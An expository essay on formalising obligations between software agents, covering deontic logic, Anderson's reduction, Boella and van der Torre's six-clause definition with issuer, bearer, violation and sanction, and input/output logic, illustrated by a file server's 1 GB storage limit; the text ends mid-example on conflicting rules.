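# Formalising obligations between artificial agents: issuer, bearer, violation, sanction and reward

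## Norms, agents and the logic of obligation

In computer science, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue an aim, and a multiagent system is a group of agents that share an environment and affect one another's results. Designers of these systems often need to impose requirements on agents they did not build and cannot control, such as requiring a buyer to pay for what it ordered or a user to keep its password secret. Formal definitions of obligation state exactly when an agent is under such a requirement. They draw on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and on theories of how agents decide what to do.

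One family of definitions treats an obligation as a relation between a normative agent, which issues a norm and can enforce it, and a bearer, whom the norm binds. Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo introduced the idea around 2000, and Boella later developed it with Leendert van der Torre. Roughly, the bearer is obliged to do something if the normative agent wants it done and would treat failure as a violation and punish it, and if the bearer would prefer to avoid the punishment.

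Suppose a file server, n, stores files for the members of an online community, one of which is an agent, a. The server forbids agent a to store more than 1 GB, on pain of exclusion from the community. This example is adapted from Boella and van der Torre's *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, where a file-sharing service sets the 1 GB limit and a separate, community-wide authority bans members that break the authority's own policies. Here a single server has both powers, which leaves only two agents to keep track of. The server can set rules because agent a depends on it for storage and membership; Boella and van der Torre treat this kind of dependence as the precondition for issuing policies at all.

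### Norms that agents can break

The server could hold agent a to 1 GB without any norm by refusing every upload that would take a past the limit, as an ordinary disk quota does. Such a quota is a hard constraint. Under a norm, which is a soft constraint, a can still choose to store 1.2 GB, so the system needs some way of dealing with the violation.

In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) give two reasons a designer might prefer the soft kind. The first comes from the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that specifications often simply rule out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to specify what should happen when it occurs. The second is that one can write a prohibition as a constraint on what agents do, but it is hard to see what constraint would express a permission to use a resource.

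The more practical reason is that in many systems nobody can impose the constraint. In a peer-to-peer network or a computing grid, each provider controls its own machine, and Boella and van der Torre see no plausible way to make providers respect community-wide policies by restricting the architecture. The community cannot force a provider to open its server to other members, so it can only give the provider a motive to do so. They also quote an observation that people routinely ignore many policies because changing circumstances have made them redundant, which suggests that systems benefit from allowing some disobedience. For one server with one disk, a quota is probably still the better engineering choice. The case for norms grows stronger as the number of independent owners increases, but norms also require somebody to monitor what the agents do.

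The standard definition in this literature, by Andrew Jones and José Carmo, allows for disobedience. It describes normative systems as "sets of agents whose interactions are norm-governed", where the norms set out how agents should ideally behave, but their actual behaviour may fall short. Boella and colleagues object that this definition is too general, because a normative system does not contain the agents subject to it, and that it leaves no room for the agents to change the norms. They instead define a normative *multiagent* system as a multiagent system together with normative systems. The agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems specify how far the agents can modify them. Following their objection, it is convenient to use "normative system" for a body of norms together with the agents that issue, apply and enforce them. The server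 n belongs to the normative system in that capacity, while the member a, as a mere user, does not.

### Standard deontic logic and what it omits

The usual starting point for a logic of norms is standard deontic logic, which grew out of von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951). It adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. Op means that it is obligatory that p. Prohibition and permission need no operators of their own: p is forbidden when O¬p holds, and permitted when O¬p does not. As Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, set it out, the system has two axioms beyond those of propositional logic:

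- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

A further rule makes every theorem of the logic obligatory, which is harmless, since nobody can fail to bring about a logical truth.

The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, and Op is true at a world when p is true in all of them. Axiom D holds because this set is never empty. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would be true in some ideal world, which is impossible.

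This theory is elegant but very thin, and it has some famous odd results. In Ross's paradox, "you ought to mail the letter" implies that you ought to mail it or burn it, since every world in which you mail the letter is a world in which you mail it or burn it. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians usually attribute such results to simplification. They take more seriously that the logic represents only the obligations that follow from norms in a given situation, not the norms themselves. The semantics also sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, although many decisions involve trading one violation against another.

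The file server example illustrates these omissions. Let x stand for "a's stored files come to at most 1 GB", and write the server's rule as Ox. The formula does not identify the issuer, since it would be the same if the limit came from a's owner, a law, or nobody in particular. It does not identify the bearer either, since Ox could equally express an administrator's duty to see that a stores no more than 1 GB. If a stores 1.2 GB, Ox remains true and the actual world is not one of the ideal ones. The formula does not connect the breach with exclusion or any other response.

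Rosaria Conte and colleagues, whose work Boella and van der Torre (2006) discuss at length in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, identify the parties to an obligation by writing the operator O with two subscripts, y for the issuer and X for the set of agents addressed. This notation does not specify how y will respond to a violation, which an agent has good reason to want to know when deciding whether to obey.

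### Anderson's reduction

A way of putting the consequence of a breach into the meaning of "obligatory" was available well before anyone applied it to software. Anderson (1958), in *A reduction of deontic logic to alethic modal logic*, a note of four pages, proposed to define obligation in terms of necessity and possibility ("alethic" modalities, in the logician's term). The definition needs one extra ingredient, a constant V, which stands for a fixed proposition. With □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", it runs:

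Op =def □(¬p → V)

One reduction of obligation defines "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if not p, then V", where V was originally a penalty. Smiley's *Relative necessity* (1963, online 2014) restates it in these terms, calling an action forbidden if doing it entails that an unspecified sanction is applied, and obligatory if omitting it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, Ernst Mally had used deontic constants in his logic decades earlier, but without the reduction.

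The definition needs the word "necessarily". Without it, the definition would be ¬p → V, with the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. Then p would be obligatory exactly when p happened to be true in a world where V is false, and everything would be obligatory in a world where V is true. With the box in front, the link between breach and V has to hold across all the possibilities, so what happens to be true in one world no longer settles what is obligatory there.

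Anderson needed one assumption about V, that it is avoidable (◇¬V). Axiom D, under which p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory, can then be proved instead of assumed.

1. Since p is obligatory, □(¬p → V).
2. Since ¬p is obligatory, □(p → V).
3. In every possible case either p or ¬p holds, so V holds in every possible case: □V.
4. That contradicts ◇¬V.

So p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory. The same assumption yields a version of "ought implies can". If p is obligatory, then p holds in every case where V does not. There is at least one such case, so p is possible. The reduction reproduces the picture of ideal worlds, which are now the possible worlds where V is false. Given the usual minimal principles for necessity, the theorems about O are the same as in standard deontic logic. Adding the principle that whatever is necessary is true yields a new theorem that few people would object to, O(Op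 → p), which means that it ought to be that whatever ought to be the case is the case.

The problem with V is that many violations are never sanctioned. Suppose that a stores 1.2 GB on Saturday and deletes the surplus on Sunday, before n has looked. Agent a has committed a breach but has not been excluded. Since ¬x can therefore occur without the penalty, □(¬x → V) is false, and the definition implies that a was never under the obligation.

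One response reads V as liability to the penalty, so that on Saturday agent a deserved exclusion even though none came. This rescues the example, but "deserves" is itself a normative word, and the reduction was appealing because it defined obligation without using any. Anderson later gave V a weaker reading. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst 2008) presents his 1967 system, in which V is "the violation" or "the bad thing", and a stricter conditional, whose two halves must be relevant to each other, replaces the box and the ordinary arrow. *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst 2006) works with the mirror image of this idea, in which p is obligatory when "the good thing" implies p. If V is merely something bad, an unpunished breach is no counterexample, because the breach may be bad whether or not anyone reacts. But this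 reading is of little use to a designer, because it gives agent a no motive to stay under 1 GB unless a already cares about the bad thing, and it specifies no action for n.

For artificial agents, the most important reading of V is as a *recognised* violation. Boella and van der Torre present their definition of obligation as an extension of Anderson's. They replace his single constant with a separate variable for each pair of a norm and an agent, which is true when someone has recognised that the agent violated the norm. For the server's rule, V(∼x, a) means that n recognises that a has failed to keep to x. Exclusion is then a further event, which may or may not follow.

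Once V is split up, the proof above no longer produces a contradiction. Suppose one server obliges a to keep a backup and another obliges a not to. Each breach now leads to its own violation, V₁ or V₂, and it follows only that one or the other must occur, □(V₁ ∨ V₂). Agent a can avoid either violation, but not both. This seems more realistic than a logic in which conflicting orders cannot exist. Boella and van der Torre still require violations to be avoidable, but as a test on new norms rather than an assumption of the logic. They define a global violation variable that is true whenever any of the separate ones is, and they allow agents to propose a norm only if it is consistent to suppose that no norm is violated.

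Recognition alone cannot account for the weekend breach, because n recognised nothing on Saturday. The two-agent definition solves this problem by referring to n's goals. In the policy-management paper's version, the normative agent has the goal that a failure to do x counts as a violation. An agent can have a goal without achieving it, so the goal, and hence the obligation, remains even though n missed the surplus. This solution requires attributing goals to a file server.

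### Beliefs, desires, goals and rules

Researchers commonly describe an agent by its beliefs, desires and goals. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, including what it expects to follow from what. Its desires are what it would like, and its goals are what it has decided to bring about. For example, the member a may believe that n checks every Monday, desire both unlimited space and continued membership, and have the goal of finishing a backup tonight.

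Describing the normative system as an agent is a deliberate metaphor. Boella and Lesmo had argued that norms are useless without sanctions, and that a sanction has to be an action of the normative system because nothing guarantees that it will follow a violation automatically. A system that decides whether to act is natural to describe as an agent. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre point out that Jones and Carmo's definition does not require the normative system to be autonomous or its behaviour to be driven by beliefs and desires. They add these attitudes so that the bearer can treat the system as another player and work out how it will respond. By 2007 they had set out the approach at length in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Normative Multi-Agent Systems*.

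The server's goals should not be taken very literally. Boella and van der Torre appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and aims, and they allow that the program inside may contain no explicit goals. Others can judge whether n has a goal only from whether it sanctions. A norm, unlike a private wish, must also be public to produce any order. On their account, the normative agent exists only because the members collectively accept it, and some or all of the members have delegated its goals to it.

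A *literal* is a propositional variable or its negation, such as x or ¬x. The sign ∼ turns a literal into its opposite, so ∼x is ¬x and ∼(¬x) is x. A *rule* L → l represents an agent's attitude. L is a set of literals describing a situation, and l is a single literal that the agent believes, desires or has as a goal in that situation, depending on the type of rule. When the attitude holds in every situation, the left side is ⊤, a sentence that is always true.

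Let s stand for "n excludes a" and b for "a has a large backup to store". Then ⊤ → ∼s can describe a's unconditional desire not to be excluded, and b → ∼x its desire to go over the limit when it has a large backup. A rule such as ∼x → f, where f stands for "the disk fills up", might be one of n's beliefs. The member a controls x directly and n controls s, so x is a *decision variable* of a and s is a decision variable of n. Neither agent can directly decide whether the disk is full, so f is a *parameter*, which changes only as a result of what they do.

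Boella and van der Torre reason about rules with input/output logic, which computes what a set of rules yields in a situation without treating the rules as true or false. They use it because the arrow in a rule differs from the arrow of propositional logic, where b → ∼x is equivalent to x → ∼b. An agent that wants to exceed the limit when there is a large backup need not want there to be no large backup when it is within the limit. Propositional logic also makes p → p always true, but an agent in some situation need not want to be there.

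An agent's desires can conflict: if going over 1 GB leads to exclusion, agent a cannot have both its backup and its membership. Each agent therefore has a *priority relation*, which ranks sets of its desires and goals. Boella and van der Torre require only that the ranking be transitive and reflexive and that it never place a set below one of its own subsets, so that satisfying more is never worse. Agents may otherwise differ in their rankings, so one member may put membership above any backup and stay within the limit, while another puts its backup first and accepts exclusion.

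The formula O(x, s | Y) means that the issuer *n* obliges the bearer *a* to see to it that x, with sanction s, in context Y. For example, Y might be the condition that *a* is a member of the community.

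## What the issuer and the bearer must want and believe

Boella and Lesmo's original definition was informal. The normative agent n's goal is for the bearer a to adopt a certain goal, n can act against a's interests if a does not adopt it, and both agents know this. In the file-server example, n wants a to adopt the goal of staying within 1 GB, n can exclude a from the community if a does not, and both know this.

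This definition does not connect the harm to the breach, so a program could not yet use it. A server that excludes members at random to free up space can also act against a's interests, but a gains nothing by obeying it. The definition also treats noticing a breach and reacting to it as a single step, although a server may log an overrun and take no action. The formal definition separates these steps. It lists five attitudes that n must have and one that a must have.

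### The six clauses

Boella and van der Torre, in *Contracts in Multiagent Systems*, state the definition as six clauses, each of which places a rule among the desires or goals of one of the agents. They attach the context Y to every clause except the third. Without that condition, n obliges a to see to it that x, with sanction s, if and only if all six of these rules are in place:

| Clause | Rule | Whose attitude | In the file-server example |
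|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊤ → x | desire and goal of n | n wants a's files to come to at most 1 GB, and aims at this |
| 2 | ∼x → V(∼x, a) | desire and goal of n | if a's files exceed 1 GB, n wants and aims to recognise a violation by a |
| 3 | ⊤ → ¬V(∼x, a) | desire of n | n would like there to be no violation by a |
| 4 | V(∼x, a) → s | desire and goal of n | if n has recognised a violation, n wants and aims to exclude a |
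| 5 | ⊤ → ∼s | desire of n | n would rather not exclude a |
| 6 | ⊤ → ∼s | desire of a | a would rather keep its membership |

The formula O(x, s | ⊤) is shorthand for this whole table. The encoding also makes V(∼x, a), like s, a decision variable of n. So a decides how much to store, and n decides whether to call the result a violation and whether to exclude a. The member a may also want to exceed the limit when it has a large backup, b → ∼x, but that desire is not part of the norm.

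The first clause is slightly weaker than Boella and Lesmo's wording, which required n to want a to *adopt* a goal. Boella and van der Torre keep this idea in their prose definition, where the issuer wants x and also wants the bearer to adopt x as its decision. In the formal clause, n wants only x. Suppose an administrator deletes a's surplus files without a's knowledge. n then has what it wanted under the formal clause, but under the prose version it still lacks a's cooperation. This hardly matters for a storage limit, since only the total counts. If the norm required an apology, it would matter who apologised, and the designer would have to write that into x.

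### What each clause contributes

A good way to understand a clause is to delete it and work out what n would then do, which requires a rule for how n chooses. In *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, Boella and van der Torre call a desire or goal *unfulfilled* by a decision if its left side is among the consequences the agent expects and its right side is not. A rule whose left side is not among those consequences therefore cannot be unfulfilled. The agent picks a decision that leaves the least important set of desires and goals unfulfilled, according to its own priority relation.

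If member a keeps its files within the 1 GB limit, n gets everything it wants by recognising no violation and not excluding a. The files are within the limit, there is no violation, a is still a member, and the rules about breaches do not apply. No other response could leave n better off, so the definition gives n no reason to punish a member that obeys.

Suppose a stores 1.2 GB and we delete clause 2, the goal of recognising violations. The server still wants the files to be smaller, and it would still exclude a member it had classed as a violator. But it has no motive to class anyone as a violator, and its desire for there to be no violations gives it a motive not to. The threat of exclusion therefore has no effect, and n's demand has no more force than a wish. Deleting clause 4 has a similar effect one step later, because n would then keep a list of offenders and do nothing with it. A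 member that cared only about its membership could exceed the limit freely. Under some theories of obligation, such a member would still be obliged, but Boella and van der Torre follow Boella and Lesmo, who held that norms without sanctions are useless.

Clauses 3 and 5 restrain n. Boella and van der Torre include them because a norm would have no effect if n could treat a as a violator or punish a when a had done nothing wrong. Without clause 5, n would not mind excluding a member that had kept to the limit, so obeying would not protect a.

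Clause 3, the desire that there be no violations, seems to matter only when n is going to exclude a anyway, perhaps because a has given away its password. That desire is then n's only reason not to issue a false verdict about storage. Otherwise, if a has obeyed, clause 5 already discourages a false verdict, because the verdict would trigger the goal of excluding a, and n would rather not exclude a. In their shorter statements of the definition, Boella and van der Torre sometimes omit both clauses. The version in their paper on social reality has three conditions: n wants x and wants a to adopt it, n has the goal of treating a failure as a violation and sanctioning it, and a desires not to be sanctioned. These conditions explain why a risks a sanction by disobeying, but not why a can expect to avoid one by obeying.

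Clause 1 is the central one for Boella and van der Torre, but deleting it would not change how n enforces the rule. The member controls x, so n's wish for x does not affect whether n recognises a breach or excludes a. The clause separates a fine from a price. Suppose the server sells extra space. Whenever a goes over 1 GB, n notes it and charges a for the excess. The server would rather avoid the bookkeeping and billing, and a would rather not pay. If V stands for the note and s for the charge, every clause holds except the first. That one fails because n does not mind how much a stores, so a has bought space rather than broken a rule.

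A selfish member, which considers only its own desires and goals, would have no reason to care about this difference. Boella and van der Torre also describe cooperative agents, which put a group's desires and goals before their own, and allow for agents that adopt their obligations as goals. An agent like that would stay under 1 GB because n wants it to, but it would have no such reason to avoid buying more space. So the first clause matters mainly to bearers that would comply without a threat.

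Clause 6 is the only one about a, and I find it the hardest to accept as part of a definition.

The definition requires the bearer to dislike the sanction because otherwise the sanction would have no effect. But suppose a plans to leave the community next week and does not mind exclusion. Under the definition, n's rule then does not bind a, even while a still uses the disk. People would usually say that a thief who would welcome prison is still obliged not to steal. The lack of a motive is a good reason for n to choose another sanction, but a weaker reason to say that a has no obligation. In practice, n also cannot tell which members of an open system it has bound, because it cannot inspect their programs. The definition could instead require that a typical member dislike exclusion, but the obligation would then no longer depend on a's own motives.

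The six clauses require certain attitudes but do not rule out others. The server might also have a desire to exclude a that outranks the desire in clause 5. All six clauses would still hold, and n would exclude a however little it stored. The restraints give n a motive to leave obedient members alone but do not guarantee that it will.

### Why the issuer enforces

Once the bearer a has broken the norm, the issuer n cannot have everything it wants. It wants to recognise the violation (clause 2), but it also wants there to be no violation (clause 3). If it recognises one, it wants to exclude a (clause 4), but it also wants not to (clause 5). Boella and van der Torre join each pair with "but" in their prose version. For example, the issuer wants no violation, but if the bearer fails, it wants the failure to count as one.

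This conflict does not make the definition inconsistent, because the rules describe what n wants, and an agent can want incompatible things, such as excluding a and keeping it. The theory requires consistency only of decisions, whose expected consequences must not include both a variable and its negation, so n cannot decide to both exclude a and keep it.

Whether n enforces the rule depends on how it ranks these wants. After a has stored 1.2 GB, n can respond in four ways. None of them fulfils the desire and goal for a to stay within 1 GB, so the table leaves out that desire and goal.

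| Response of n | Other desires unfulfilled | Other goals unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the violation and excludes a | that there be no violation; not to exclude a | none |
| Recognises the violation but keeps a | that there be no violation; to exclude a violator | to exclude a violator |
| Does neither | to recognise the breach | to recognise the breach |
| Excludes a without recognising a violation | to recognise the breach; not to exclude a | to recognise the breach |

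If n only counted its unfulfilled desires, it would ignore the breach, since that leaves one unfulfilled and full enforcement leaves two. The general condition on priority relations, that satisfying more desires is never worse, does not rank these options, because they leave different desires unfulfilled and neither set contains the other.

An issuer n that ranks its goals above its desires will enforce the norm, because only the first response leaves no further goal unfulfilled, even though it leaves two desires unfulfilled. This works because Boella and van der Torre make recognising and sanctioning both desires and goals, but make the two restraints, "no violation" and "no exclusion", desires only. If the restraints were goals as well, n's goals would conflict, and putting goals first would not settle what n should do.

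The definition does not require n to have this ranking, though. A lenient server that cares more about keeping its members than about punishing them could satisfy all six clauses and never exclude anyone. The member would still have an obligation, but if it knew n's ranking, it could safely ignore the limit. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, present this kind of result as something their model explains, since it covers many ways an agent can violate a norm in the belief that no sanction will follow.

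To avoid the conflict, a designer could make the restraints conditional. The server would desire that there be no violation *if a has kept to the limit* (x → ¬V(∼x, a)), and desire not to exclude a *if there is no violation* (¬V(∼x, a) → ∼s). These rules still protect obedient members. After a breach that n has recognised, neither applies, so full enforcement would leave only the original desire for x unfulfilled. This may well be the better design for a simple server. Its disadvantage is that n would no longer have any desire against punishing a violator. Real issuers often have reason to avoid enforcement, since exclusion may lose the community a useful member, and the unconditional desires let a bearer take that into account.

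### What the definition does not require

The bearer, a, does not have to want x. Apart from disliking the sanction, it can have any desires and goals, including a strong desire to store 3 GB. The definition therefore suits agents that other people have built, since n can bind a without changing a's aims. It also doesn't require n to have any right to make the demand, so a robber's threat seems to fit too.

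More surprisingly, the definition does not require a to be able to do x. Boella and van der Torre allow x to be either a decision variable of a or a parameter, which no agent controls directly. Parameters are useful because issuers often care more about results than about particular acts, but the definition does not require a to be able to affect the parameter. Let x now stand for "the disk has free space", and suppose other members have filled the disk with files that a cannot delete. The server wants free space, and it aims to treat the lack of it as a violation by a and to exclude a for it. If the other clauses also hold, the server has obliged a to do something it cannot do.

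Anderson's reduction excluded obligations of this kind because it assumed that V was avoidable. Boella and van der Torre's test for new norms requires that it be consistent to suppose that no norm is violated. This obligation would pass, because it is consistent to suppose that the disk has free space, even though a cannot bring this about. A designer could exclude such obligations by adding a seventh clause, which requires that at least one decision open to a leads to x.

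The sanction may also be either a decision variable of n or a parameter. Boella and Lesmo said that n *can* act against a's interests, but the formal version does not require this ability. For example, n might aim to punish a by cutting off its internet connection, over which n has no influence. If a would dislike losing the connection, the clauses hold even though n cannot carry out the threat.

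Finally, the sanction does not have to be heavy enough to deter. Clause 6 requires a to dislike exclusion, but not more than it dislikes losing its backup. This seems right, because otherwise breaking a norm would show that it had never been an obligation. But the clause does create an odd threshold. A member that minds exclusion very slightly is under the full obligation, while one that does not mind at all is under none, although the two will probably behave in the same way.

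### Private beliefs and public rules

Boella and Lesmo's definition ended with the condition that both agents know about n's goal and power. None of the six clauses includes this condition. The clauses do involve n's beliefs, since n acts on the rule ∼x → V(∼x, a) only when it believes that a has exceeded the limit, but they set no condition on what a must believe about n.

Boella and van der Torre's early formal version defines when a *believes* that it is obliged, so each of n's attitudes appears as something that a attributes to n. For example, a believes that n wants x and that n aims to recognise a failure as a violation. The 2005 paper on trust likewise describes an agent that attributes goals and desires to the system that creates and enforces its obligations. Later versions drop "a believes that" and refer directly to n's attitudes, which they treat as public.

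The two approaches differ when agent a is mistaken about the rule. Suppose the limit is 1 GB, but a has read an old help page that gives it as 2 GB, and stores 1.5 GB. On the belief-based definition, a believes that it must stay within 2 GB, and it has done so. This belief explains a's behaviour well, and another agent would need to know it to predict what a will do next, but it does not settle whether a has broken the rule. On the later definition, a was obliged to stay within 1 GB, so it is in breach. An administrator needs this second answer to decide whether to exclude a, and might also want to know about the help page before acting.

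Referring directly to n's attitudes creates its own problem, because n might have goals it has told nobody about. For example, the server's operator might quietly configure it to exclude anyone who stores films. If all six clauses held, every member that dislikes exclusion would then have an obligation it could not discover. Requiring n's attitudes to be public prevents this.

Boella and van der Torre explain the requirement by contrasting predictions with expectations. One agent can predict what another will do without the other knowing. An expectation, in their sense, describes what someone wants the agent to do, and the agent has to know about it, since it is supposed to act partly because others expect it to. A secret rule about films could at most help someone predict whom the server will exclude.

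Publicity also follows from their view that a normative system exists only through its members' collective acceptance, since such a system could hardly have a goal that nobody had heard of. The formal model is looser, requiring only that at least one real agent describe the system as an agent. But it is stricter in giving each system a single set of attitudes, the same for everybody. Two members cannot attribute different limits to n, so the model cannot represent the member with the old help page. This is a reasonable simplification for a community that publishes its rules in one place. The belief-based version is more useful where agents often misread the rules.

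### Why attribute wants to a normative system

The definition depends on treating a server, or a body of law, as an agent with desires. Boella and van der Torre sum up their approach as "Your wish is my command", meaning that the desires and goals of the normative agent are the obligations of the other agents. The phrase fits clause 1 but is too broad for the whole definition, because a wish of n becomes an obligation of a only when the other five clauses also hold. For example, the server's wish not to exclude a does not require a to do anything, and a wish that members would donate spare disks would not, on its own, oblige them to do so.

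They justify this with Dennett's intentional stance, a procedure for predicting what a thing will do. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and assumes that it will pursue its goals in light of its beliefs. Boella and van der Torre mention that people even describe a screw as unwilling. In the server example, a might reason that n can measure disk use, that n's purpose is to keep space available for everyone, and that n will therefore act against members that take too much.

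Describing n in terms of beliefs, desires and goals is practical because the member a already has a procedure for making its own decisions from these, and can use it to work out n's decision as well. If n is a server that excludes every member above 1 GB without exception, a doesn't need this procedure, since one line of code would predict the response equally well. Attributing wants becomes worthwhile when n has to weigh one consideration against another, for example when the member over the limit also hosts files that the whole community uses.

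One objection is that a legal code is a text and has no desires. Boella and van der Torre accept that the metaphor is incomplete, because social entities can act only through their members and representatives. They reply that people delegate goals to the system, and that these goals are the content of its norms. Following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, they add that a social order needs continuous enforcement to survive. The system therefore forms the subgoals of treating non-conforming behaviour as a violation and of sanctioning it. On this view, clauses 2 and 4 describe how n pursues the goal in clause 1.

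They also cite the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who accepts that one can ascribe goals and beliefs to groups, somewhat metaphorically. The metaphor is still used. Pascucci, Markovich and colleagues treat a normative system as an agent that grants powers in order to help fulfil its desires.

This reply is more convincing for the file server than for a legal code. The server is a program that acts, so agent a can check its predictions against what the server does. A legal code does nothing by itself, so a citizen has to predict the conduct of judges and police, who have desires of their own. Boella and van der Torre also go further than Dennett here, as they partly acknowledge. Dennett's method applies to things that already exist, whereas their normative systems exist only because people attribute attitudes to them.

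The reply is also in some tension with their view that behaviour is the only evidence of an agent's goals. The server that fines members for exceeding 1 GB and the server that sells them extra space respond to an overrun in the same way, so someone who watched only their responses could not tell which had imposed an obligation. The appeal to delegated goals answers this, but it means looking at the members as well as the server. A member that stores 1.2 GB has broken a rule if the members set the limit because the disk is small and everyone needs room, but only owes a charge if they set it as the point at which charges begin.

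## Obligations that hold only under a condition

Without a condition, the six clauses bind agent a to the 1 GB limit whether or not a belongs to the community. If the server n also sells storage to outsiders, who may store as much as they pay for, the limit should bind a only while a is a member. O(x, s | Y) expresses this condition through the context Y, a set of literals that here contains only *member*.

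Boella and van der Torre put Y on the left side of every rule except the one in clause 3:

| Clause | Rule | In the file-server example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y → x | if a is a member, n wants a to stay within 1 GB, and aims at this |
| 2 | Y ∧ ∼x → V(∼x, a) | if a is a member and exceeds the limit, n wants and aims to recognise a violation |
| 4 | Y ∧ V(∼x, a) → s | if a is a member and n has recognised a violation, n wants and aims to exclude a |
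| 5 | Y → ∼s | if a is a member, n would rather not exclude it |
| 6 | Y → ∼s | if a is a member, it would rather not lose its membership |

Agent n unconditionally desires that there be no violation, so it has a motive not to treat an outsider as a violator either. The condition makes clause 6 easier to meet, because agent a needs to dislike exclusion only while it is a member.

In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre also require n to have assigned the goal in clause 1 to a. For example, n might want small files and free disk space, and assign agent a the goal of keeping its own files small and an administrator the goal of keeping disk space free.

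Each rule in the table must either appear among the agents' desires and goals or follow from rules that do, so the definition needs a logic that determines which rules follow from which.

### Why the condition is not an ordinary "if"

The "if … then" of propositional logic, called material implication, is true whenever its condition is false. Suppose n's goal were to make the sentence "if a is a member, a stores at most 1 GB" true in this sense. An outsider with 50 GB of files would then fulfil the goal. Expelling a member that had stored 1.2 GB would also fulfil it, even though exclusion is supposed to be n's response when the goal is not fulfilled.

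By contrast, the rule member → x produces no goal when a is not a member, so a has nothing to fulfil or frustrate.

Material implication also fails to represent norms that somebody has violated. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) uses the example of the norm that nobody should kill, in a situation where somebody has killed. Let k mean that somebody has killed. If ⊤ → ¬k is read as a material implication, it is equivalent to ¬k. This contradicts the fact that k, and classical logic derives every sentence from a contradiction. If ⊤ → ¬k is read as a rule, it produces ¬k as an obligation, which is consistent with the fact that k.

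One could instead keep conditionals as sentences and change their truth values. Rossi and Sprenger (2025) combine an "ought" operator with a trivalent conditional, which can take a third value besides true and false. In this kind of semantics, a conditional with a false condition takes the third value, so the sentence about members is not true of an outsider. Boella and van der Torre go further and give rules no truth values at all.

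### Deriving rules from other rules

David Makinson and van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. The input is a description of the situation, and the output is what the rules tell an agent to believe, want or do in that situation. Boella and van der Torre use a simplified version with four derivation rules:

- **Strengthening the input (SI):** from p → r, derive p ∧ q → r. If n wants members to stay within the limit, it wants members who are on holiday to stay within it.
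- **Disjunction of the input (OR):** from p ∧ q → r and p ∧ ¬q → r, derive p → r. If n wants this of members on holiday and of members not on holiday, it wants it of members.
- **Cumulative transitivity (CT):** from p → q and p ∧ q → r, derive p → r. The output of one rule can serve as input to another.
- **Identity (Id):** derive p → p, whatever p is.

Different selections of these give four output operations:

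| Operation | Name | Derivation rules |
|---|---|---|
| out₁ | simple-minded | SI |
| out₂ | basic | SI, OR |
| out₃ | simple-minded reusable | SI, CT |
| out₄ | basic reusable | SI, OR, CT |

Adding identity to any of them gives a "throughput" operation, which passes the input through to the output.

The simplified version allows only a set of literals on the left of a rule and a single literal on the right. The full logic allows any formulas on either side, and has further derivation rules for combining and weakening outputs. Weakening would bring back Ross's paradox about the letter. The simplified version avoids the paradox because it cannot express a duty to do one thing or another. This also excludes sensible duties such as "delete the excess or buy more space", unless the designer invents a new variable for each one.

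Boella and van der Torre use out₃ in their definition of obligation. The following derivation from two of n's goals illustrates what it adds to out₁:

1. member ∧ ∼x → V(∼x, a). This is n's goal of recognising a violation.
2. member ∧ V(∼x, a) → s. This is n's goal of excluding a violator.
3. member ∧ ∼x ∧ V(∼x, a) → s. This follows from line 2 by SI.
4. member ∧ ∼x → s. This follows from lines 1 and 3 by CT.

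Line 4 links the breach directly to the sanction, which neither of the original goals does. With out₁, the derivation would stop at line 3, and n would have the goal of excluding a only once the facts included n's recognition of the violation.

Boella and van der Torre say they choose out₃ because it does not satisfy identity. This is a reason to avoid the throughput operations, but it does not favour out₃ over out₁, out₂ and out₄, which also lack identity. The better argument for CT is that it lets rules form chains, which the theory also relies on elsewhere. Boella and van der Torre do not explain why they leave out OR, but its absence has little effect when n knows the facts. If n has one rule for members on holiday and another for the rest, it can apply whichever fits, even though out₃ does not merge them into one general rule.

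They object to identity because of counts-as rules, by which the normative system treats a plain fact as an institutional one. A fenced field may count as property, but they think it is wrong for a fence to count as a fence, since the legal category and the physical fact are different kinds of thing. Identity would be even stranger for goals, since n would have an overrun as a goal whenever one occurred.

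Many logics of conditional obligation accept the principle that A is obligatory given A. Pigozzi and van der Torre list it among the axioms of the standard system, where a conditional obligation depends on the best worlds in which its condition holds. The axiom is trivial there because A is true in all the best worlds where A is true, although Rossi and Sprenger still count "if A then ought A" among the classical problems. The axiom would not be trivial for n, which acts on its goals.

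### When rules conflict

Strengthening the input means that a general rule still applies in special cases, including cases where another rule requires the opposite. Boella and van der Torre deal with this by a method that comes from the logic of belief change, which discards as few rules as possible:

1. Find the sets of rules whose output is consistent, both internally and with the input. Keep only the *maximal* ones, to which one cannot add another rule without losing consistency.
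2. Among these, select the sets that the agent's priority relation ranks highest.
3. Compute the output of each selected set.

Their example has three rules, here labelled r₁ to r₃. The letters m, n, o and p stand for arbitrary propositions, so n does not refer to the server here.

- r₁: ⊤ → m
- r₂: p → n
- r₃: o → ¬m

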